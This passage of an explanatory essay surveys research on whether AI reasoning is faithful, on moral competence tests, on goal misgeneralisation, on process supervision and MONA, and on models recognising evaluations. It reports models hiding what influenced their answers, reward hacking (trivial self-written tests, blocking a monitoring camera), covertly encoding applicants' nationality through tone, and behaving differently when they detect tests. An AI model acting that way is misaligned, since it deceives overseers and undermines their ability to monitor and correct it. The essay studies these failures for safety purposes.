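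Eulig suggests using an agent's explanation to predict the result under conditions that the agent did not use to support it, then running the simulation to test the prediction. This would have exposed four of the seven cases. Exposing the other three required a recalculation with the known measure, which scientists would not have when looking for something new. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how many future errors they would catch. A wrong explanation can also pass every check that scientists think to run.

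The study used one simulation, and one person classified the results, so it shows that these failures happen but not how common they are. Eulig accepts that testing results is enough when a system will keep facing the same kind of cases. But scientists want to apply a finding where nobody has tested it, and they use its explanation to judge how far it extends. The three agents' explanation would have led a physicist to expect their measure to keep working as long as electrons produced compact showers, but the measure depended on how many photons arrived.

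### Testing written reasoning with hints

Eulig assumed, without testing it separately, that the agents' reports described how they had actually reached their conclusions. Other researchers have tested this assumption on reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

A common test is to plant a hint, which Anthropic compared in 2025 to slipping a student a note that says the answer is A before an exam. The researchers asked a model a question with and without a hint, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. A faithful explanation would mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Claude's working was about 1.4 times as long on average when it didn't mention the hint, so brevity doesn't explain the omission. Claude often went through the options one by one, as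 if that was how it had found the answer.

Later research found higher rates. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced models that anyone can download.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its working | 55.4% |
| In both its working and its answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |

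Models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 88% of cases, but in their final answers in only about 33%, so someone who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence. The 88% figure also overstates how often models acknowledged that influence, because the researchers counted keywords, which can appear even when a model doesn't admit that it followed the hint.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers count. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported an overall rate of faithful reasoning of 69.7% using one automatic method of classifying models' working and 82.6% using another. The paper also found that models were less open about hints that applied social pressure, such as a user's own opinion, than about hints that involved breaking rules. So the improvement since 2025 may be partly real and partly due to differences in models, hints and counting.

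People don't usually plant hints in their questions, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. It used pairs of questions whose answers should be consistent, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. If a model says yes to both and argues plausibly each time, at least one of the arguments probably didn't produce the answer. The rate of such contradictions was as high as 13% for some commercial models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its written reasoning turned on.

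That Claude model had not mentioned most of Anthropic's hints. The results seem to conflict, perhaps because the second test detects only reasoning that leads to inconsistent answers. A model could give consistent answers and pass by always favouring the more famous place and inventing a geographical argument for it.

A foolish sentence in a model's working may have had no influence on its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which replacing a model's correct working with wrong or irrelevant text did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task. In another experiment, strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. In a third, between 30% and 60% of the steps in some models' working had little effect on their answers to maths questions. The researchers interviewed by the magazine acknowledged that these results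 may not apply to the newest commercial models.

### Why hard problems are different

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that for hard enough problems, models cannot keep all their reasoning out of the text. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word or part of a word that it writes. Each layer can build on the one before, so a model with $L$ layers can do at most about $L$ steps in a row before it has to write something. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to a scratchpad, on which the model writes an intermediate result and then reads it back. If a problem takes $K$ steps that must follow one another, the number of passes through the layers is at least

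$$\frac{K}{L}$$

A model with 100 layers would need at least 50 passes to solve a problem with 5,000 such steps, and it would have to send intermediate results through the text 49 times.

For easy tasks such as classification, however, *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that a model can answer in a single pass, and that deleting its written reasoning does not hurt its performance. Copying a hint takes very few steps, so Anthropic's experiment tested models on the kind of task that least requires written reasoning. The low rates it found are therefore poor evidence that a model could hide the work behind a long calculation. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) makes a similar distinction in medicine between diagnosing a mysterious illness and recognising an obvious abnormality on an X-ray.

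However, the argument guarantees only that some of the reasoning goes through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that the text could look harmless while the reasoning people would object to happens elsewhere. For example, a judge model might need to write pages of working to compare two long proofs, but favouring the one with the more confident tone might take only one step, which it could leave unwritten.

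Incomplete reasoning can still help a reader detect misbehavior. In OpenAI's 2025 research, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of the cases in which the model cheated on tests, while one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%.

New designs may weaken the argument by letting models do more before they write. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's Astra model would make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique runs the same layers repeatedly, so $r$ repetitions would raise the number of unwritten steps from $L$ to about $rL$. According to 吕 (2026), *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest sequence of steps in its leading models, including Astra, is at most twice as long as GPT-4's. If so, the argument still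 applies to long problems. OpenAI has said that Astra could evade monitoring of its written reasoning when instructed to in tests, though perhaps mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

### Acceptable moral answers

A physicist can test an explanation by running another simulation, but nobody can test a moral judgment that way, so people have to rely more on the reasons for it.

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Tests of AI often confuse the two. A model is trained on so much moral argument that it may be able to imitate a good answer without moral competence. The researchers call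 this the facsimile problem and recommend testing models on cases unlike any in their training data.

They also recommend varying both details that should matter and details that shouldn't. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university, gives the example of lying to one's spouse. It matters whether the lie protects a surprise party, but not whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model should change its answer in response to the party but not the day of the week.

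Models have failed tests of this kind. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy, Guyot and their co-authors (2025) hid morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models were significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts.

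Models' stated reasons don't always fit their choices either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and classified their reasoning on a six-stage scale of moral development. All of the models wrote mostly in the style of the two highest stages, but some used these arguments to justify choices typical of lower stages.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) replies that critics have overstated their evidence. Models and people each wrote guides to what a good analysis of a case should consider. The models' guides covered 83% to 89% of the considerations in the human guides and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant considerations. This is good evidence that models can recognise what matters when asked to list it. But a model could write an excellent list and still choose option (A) because of its label, so the list does not establish moral competence as Haas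 and colleagues define it.

People may also disagree about what is relevant. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects to tests that use human answers as the standard, because people with different values would set different standards. Few people would defend treating the day of the week as relevant, but many disagree about whether someone who can save only one person may choose a relative. Tests that change only plainly irrelevant details avoid most of this problem, but they can show only that a model lacks competence, not that it has it.

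Haas and colleagues argue that competence matters even when a model's answers are already acceptable, because it is likely to be the best evidence that the model will go on giving acceptable answers when it is widely used, for example to help allocate organs for transplant. Suppose a model picks the patient in greatest need in every test, but only because the testers always listed that patient first. It would make bad decisions at a hospital that lists patients alphabetically.

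### What showing the reasoning does to people

People who can read a model's reasoning may notice when it goes wrong. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing the reasoning also helps people judge when to overrule the model. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data.

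The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged each of 40 candidates twice, before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. They earned money for each correct decision. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both saw only ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest effect on the correct answer. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. One group saw none of the AI's reasoning, another saw a short version, and a third saw a long version.

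| Reasoning shown | Agreed with AI, same information | Agreed with AI, extra information | Accuracy gain with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants sensibly agreed with the AI less once they had information it lacked. But those who saw its reasoning still agreed more often than those who didn't, although the reasoning could not have taken personality fit into account. The long version of the reasoning was no more persuasive than the brief one.

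The smaller gains in accuracy in the last column exaggerate the harm to people's final decisions. Seeing the reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate with the first 20 candidates, because they followed good advice more often, so they had less room to improve. The task was also artificial, with a formula for the right answer, and Chen and colleagues point out that experts might behave differently.

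The AI in this experiment lacked a fact that the reader had, so its reasoning was incomplete but not necessarily bad. A hospital's program might similarly lack something a patient told the doctor in person. If people give too much weight to reasoning they know is incomplete, a hospital or bank can't count on them to catch errors just because it shows them the reasoning.

### When bad reasons count against the answer

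If people can check an answer directly, as they could with the Riemann proof, they don't need to determine what produced it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, makes a similar point about AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes. Scientists don't know what associations it relies on, but its predictions seem to work. She adds that people want right answers for the right reasons so that they can trust these systems even when answers are hard to verify.

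When nobody can check the answer, the effect of a bad reason depends on whether it produced the answer. Let $f$ be the probability that it did, $g$ the chance that an answer produced this way is correct, and $a$ the chance that the answer is correct if the stated reason played no part. Then

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{bad reason})=fg+(1-f)a$$

Suppose a judge model has to choose between two answers and gives a bad reason for its verdict. If that reason didn't produce the verdict, the verdict has a 95% chance of being correct ($a$). If it did, the chance is 50% ($g$), no better than guessing. When there is an 80% chance that the stated reason produced the verdict ($f$), the overall chance that the verdict is correct falls to 59%. When $f$ is only 10%, it is still about 90%.

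People can estimate $f$ with the same test that a lender could use on Marta's letter. For the Tips ads, they could delete B's "Under 100 Characters" label and ask o3-mini again. If it now preferred A, the label had probably influenced its first verdict. If it kept choosing B however they changed the label, the emoji and the layout, its stated reasons probably didn't describe the process that produced the verdict. They would still have to find out whether that process was any good, and a record of accurate verdicts on varied cases would help.

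The value of $g$ depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models very rarely reached right answers through invalid working in mathematics, but often gave flawed reasons for correct choices between two answers. A maths problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning will hardly ever lead to the right one. A serious error in a model's working is therefore a strong reason to doubt an unchecked result. But if the result is known to be right, the model probably did some sound work that the written working doesn't accurately show. A correct choice between two answers doesn't provide the same evidence of sound work, because a guess would be right half the time.

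A method based on bad reasoning can also work very well for a while. The three physics agents' explanation was wrong, but their measure separated the particles at 10 metres and failed only at 25. In such cases $g$ is high under familiar conditions and low elsewhere, so a bad reason may be a strong objection to using the same method later even when it is a weak objection to the current answer.

Even if a decision process is sound, an inaccurate account of it can harm someone who has to act on that account. If Marta's bank had good grounds to refuse her but its letter blamed debts she doesn't have, she would use her appeal to disprove the debts. The bank might be entitled to keep its decision, but it should send her a new letter and give her another chance to reply.

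## Training AI to take only steps its overseers approve

Marta's bank has to account for one decision at a time, but companies also build AI agents that take thousands of steps on their own. Nobody can ask for a letter explaining every step. The developers of these agents need alignment assurance, meaning evidence that a system will keep acting on the intended goals in situations nobody has tested. Good behaviour in tests is not enough, because agents with different goals can behave identically in every test.

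### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

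The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. By contrast, the water utility's program simply became inaccurate when R.K. changed districts. An agent with the wrong goal stays competent, so it can do more harm than one that gets confused.

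The agent's training record could not have revealed the problem. Compare two hypotheses, that the agent is after the coin and that it is after the end of the level:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{end}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{coin})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{end})}\times\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}$$

While the coin is always at the end, both goals lead to the same record, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and ten thousand more perfect levels would not change the odds. But suppose the researchers move the coin once, and that a coin-seeker would miss it 5% of the time and an end-seeker 90% of the time. If the agent misses the coin, the odds that it is an end-seeker rise by a factor of 18.

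Training can't distinguish the two goals either. It would correct an agent that misjudged its jumps, because those mistakes would lose points on ordinary levels, but an agent that ran for the end lost no points by doing so.

Many other goals can fit the same record. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

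More varied training helps. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the researchers spread the cheese over a fairly large area. Developers also have to think of what to vary, which is easy in a game with one coin and much harder for an agent that runs a company's accounts.

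### Marking the answer or the working

Developers might hope to learn more about an AI system, and train better habits into it, by judging how it works as well as what it achieves. In outcome supervision they judge only the final result, while in process supervision they judge the individual steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on primary-school maths problems.

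For outcome supervision, the researchers had a language model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those that ended in the right number, and repeated this for several rounds. For process supervision, they trained the same model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The two versions got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% with outcome supervision and 22.3% with process supervision. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's had a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the process-trained model's. Overall, the outcome-trained model reached the right answer without a faulty step on about 61% of the problems, and the process-trained model did so on about 69%.

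One problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model calculated that he uses six a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

The error rates for steps are rough because raters checked only 200 correct answers per model and often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if we count only the faults that both raters saw, so the gap is in the same direction but small.

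Outcome supervision also required much less labelling, since it needed only a number for each problem. The researchers also got many of the benefits of process supervision from final answers. They trained a second model, a grader, to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final results only 77% of the time. Apparently, recognising a bad step was easier for the grader than solving the problem. When the researchers used this grader to train the first model and to choose among its solutions, only 5.5% of correct answers had a faulty step in their reasoning.

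Uesato and colleagues warn that outcome supervision, which rewards an AI only for its final results, may not work outside mathematics, where a faulty step usually leads to a wrong answer. An assistant trained to raise customers' satisfaction ratings might get higher ratings by manipulating customers. They recommend outcome supervision where people have a reliable and complete measure of success, and process supervision elsewhere.

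Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that process supervision could improve the answers too. Working at OpenAI on harder, competition-style problems, they trained one grader on about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many solutions. The step grader scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 95% each would give about 60%, so a solution with many doubtful steps scored badly even if none was clearly wrong.

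The step grader's choices were correct on 78.2% of the competition-style problems. On recent science and maths exams that the models could not have seen in training, it got 72.9% right and the outcome grader 63.8%. Lightman and colleagues call this a "negative alignment tax", because the method they consider safer also performed better. However, they tested only how well the graders chose between finished solutions. They did not use the step grader's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Such training might have taught the model to write steps that merely looked good.

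### What training on answers has done since

That risk is one reason DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, rejected step graders for its R1 model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which a model learns to earn high rewards in ways its developers would not want. DeepSeek also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to judge whether one was right. It trained an early version, R1-Zero, with simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so the company added training on examples of readable reasoning.

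There is a good argument that rewarding correct answers also favours sound reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, it will earn more reward on average and become more common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) develops this argument mathematically and notes exceptions.

Hard problems may be one of them. If only one attempt in 100 is sound, a batch of eight will contain no sound attempt about 92% of the time, and any reward in that batch will go to a lucky guess or a shortcut. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined problems that models rarely solved at first. Even the correct answers tended to come with poor reasoning, and further training on outcomes did not improve that reasoning.

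Models can also learn to answer correctly without using their written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off at different points and checked whether the model already favoured its final answer. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell during training on 19 tasks. On 17 tasks, the answer became harder for a second model to work out from the reasoning alone. Where the written reasoning mattered least, models trained to answer directly improved about as much as models trained to reason first.

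This seems fixable, at least in small models. Yu and colleagues also rewarded reasoning for influencing the answer and for being complete enough to follow, and accuracy was as high as when they rewarded only answers. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found that a reward based 90% on steps and 10% on the answer produced the most logically valid reasoning, although that reasoning scored only 0.60 out of 1 for validity.

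### Rewarding one step at a time

Judging steps doesn't remove every incentive to cheat. If training adjusts an earlier step using rewards from later ones, the agent can learn to take a harmless-looking step now because it makes cheating possible later. In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a training method that removes this incentive.

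Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward from the current step $i$ to the last step $T$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

Here $r(s_j,a_j)$ is the reward for taking action $a_j$ in situation $s_j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what might happen. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds an overseer's forecast:

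$$\max_{a_i}\;\big[\,r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i)\,\big]$$

The first term is the immediate reward for the step, and the second is the overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer understood why each step would be useful.

In a simple example, an agent on a small grid has to push a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01. If it takes 10 moves to push in one box, and 25 to block the camera's view and push in two, the honest plan earns 0.90 and the cheating plan 1.75, so ordinary training favours cheating. With MONA, the extra point comes too late to reinforce the moves that block the camera. Those moves lose 0.01 each, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve them.

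The forecast must not depend on what happened after the step. If the overseer waited to see the score and then approved the moves that led to it, the AI would earn approval for cheating, and MONA would become ordinary training again.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on this camera game and on two tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared it with ordinary training that used the same rewards for each step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from Farquhar and colleagues' released data for a neural network that played the camera game. After ordinary training, the network cheated 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. After MONA training with a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

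In a programming task, the model wrote tests for a piece of code, then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for testing the code thoroughly. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a set of good tests that the researchers had held back.

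The third task resembles Marta's case. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model wrote summaries that never mentioned nationality but hinted at it through their tone. One summary described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the new summary stressed how little money she had left after expenses. The model then used the tone to decide. It scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers swapped nationalities. With MONA, it scored about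 as well as possible without that information, and swapping nationalities made little difference.

One run suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. In that run, the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before this training began.

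These results are good evidence that MONA can remove an incentive that designers know about. They are weaker evidence about large systems, because both language tasks had only two steps and the researchers had built each opportunity to cheat.

### What approval costs

Requiring approval would probably have ruled out AlphaGo's move 37, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA could block other excellent plans too. They point out that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which was exactly what its designers wanted. When the reward is imperfect, a plan nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

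An agent trained with MONA can do things its overseer could not have done, since people can often recognise a good step they would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each step correctly forecasts how well an expert would do after it, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. This holds because the expert's choice is always among the steps the agent can pick, and the agent picks the step with the best forecast. If the forecasts came from a perfect player, the agent would play perfectly too.

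How much to give up depends on what a bad plan could do. Suppose 90% of the plans that overseers can't follow are good and gain 1 unit each, while the other 10% cause harm $H$. Allowing them all is worthwhile only if

$$0.9\times1>0.1\times H\quad\Rightarrow\quad H<9$$

A lost game of Go is well under that limit, but an agent with access to a hospital's records could easily exceed it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited. They developed it for later systems that people might not be able to catch cheating. AI agents have become much more capable since then, so their advice may already be out of date.

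An agent trained on approval also learns its overseer's mistakes, such as the old rule in Go against fourth-line shoulder hits. It can learn to flatter the overseer too, since flattery takes only one step. In the programming task, it could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so it depends on steps being small enough for the overseer to judge.

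Approving each step would not have fixed the CoinRun agent either. On the training levels, an overseer would have approved every move to the right, whether they wanted the agent to get the coin or reach the end. MONA controls which plans are rewarded in training, but an agent may still learn the wrong goal from steps that were all correct. Approval would help if the agent had to state its plan, the stated plan was faithful, and the overseer could see that it never mentioned a coin.

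### Can AI help overseers judge?

Overseers would block fewer good plans if they could understand more of them. They could ask another AI to explain a step or look for flaws in it, much as a Go player can use KataGo to examine a strange move. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could also commission a research team or set up a market in which people bet on how well a plan will turn out.

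Better forecasters may also help an agent cheat. In the loan task, traders in such a market might notice that the summary's tone revealed the applicant's nationality. They would then correctly predict a high score and have no reason to say why. The overseer would see the confident forecast and approve the summary, rewarding the agent for the hidden message.

DeepSeek later had some success with AI graders in mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) begin *DeepSeekMath-V2* from the observation that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning". They trained one model to find faults in written proofs and score each proof, and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. But it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing the faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real. The average quality of the fault reports,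 as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate.

The approach works because checking a specific fault is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, AI models replaced the human experts who had been scoring proofs, and in spot checks the models' scores agreed well with experts' judgments. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on a university competition where the best human score was 90.

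A fault that the first model misses is harder to catch, because the second model has nothing to check. Shao and colleagues reduced this risk by running the first model many times on each proof. That catches random slips, but repeated runs of one model may all miss the same fault, as KataGo's copies did with rings. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that step graders have systematic biases that a model trained on their scores can exploit. In mathematics, people can compare the graders with experts or translate the proof into Lean. An overseer who relies on AI to judge a ten-year business plan has no such check, and must trust an assistant whose goals raise the same questions as the agent's.

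Learned overseers can also be too weak to be useful. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with a model trained on examples. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, which illustrates that an agent can avoid cheating by doing very little. The training runs were very short, so the result is weak evidence of how well a learned overseer could do with more training.

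### Can behavioural tests be enough?

Since training by approval can't guarantee the right goal, developers still have to decide how much to rely on tests. The case for testing starts with CoinRun, where moving the coin exposed the wrong goal without anyone looking inside the agent, and a little variety in training largely corrected it. If developers test an agent in enough different situations, any wrong goal that would matter in practice should produce bad behaviour in at least one of them. People also judge each other's goals mainly by behaviour.

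This argument holds only if the agent behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. CoinRun's agent couldn't tell a test from a real game, but language models often can. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if a model can respond to signs that it is in a test, no finite set of behavioural tests can uniquely identify its goals. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it detects a test can produce the same test results. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model to behave in the second way. It complied perfectly when a prompt made clear that it was a test, but behaved differently without such a clear sign. This shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

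Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of the tasks it believes are real. In 1,000 tests, it will fail to recognise about ten, and there is a 60% chance that it takes no shortcut in them. If it takes none, the usual bound, which assumes that future cases are drawn in the same way as the test cases, would put its rate of shortcuts below 0.3%, even though the rate in real use is close to 5%.

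Recent models recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models in a few months. Anthropic looked for test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 using tools that examine a model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic reported little about how those choices changed, so outsiders can't tell whether awareness made the model behave better, worse or much the same.

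Two studies from November 2026 tried to measure the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1). peralice calls the results, which come from a single task, very tentative.

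*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, whereas people usually fear that models will behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Models behaved substantially better when told the test's true purpose and substantially worse when told a false one.

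The two results may be compatible, because the sentence given to Fable 5.2 also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour. Both suggest that models respond to what a test appears to measure. If so, a good score may partly reflect how well a model infers the test's purpose, and a bad score may exaggerate the danger.

Defenders of testing can fairly reply that Hsu and Arnesen found this out by studying behaviour. OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use, which will help it judge how far to trust the tests. Santos-Grueiro also considers tests useful because they can find failures and show that a model behaves well under particular conditions. Tests may be enough for an agent that sorts invoices, if people also check samples of its real work.

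Evidence from real use isn't enough for an agent that could do serious damage the first time it misbehaves, because it can't cover situations that have never come up, such as the agent's first chance to switch off its own monitoring. Developers can simulate that chance, but an agent capable of using it may also be able to recognise the simulation. They would also need other evidence, such as measurements of what happens inside the model, and someone would still have to establish that those measurements track the model's goals.
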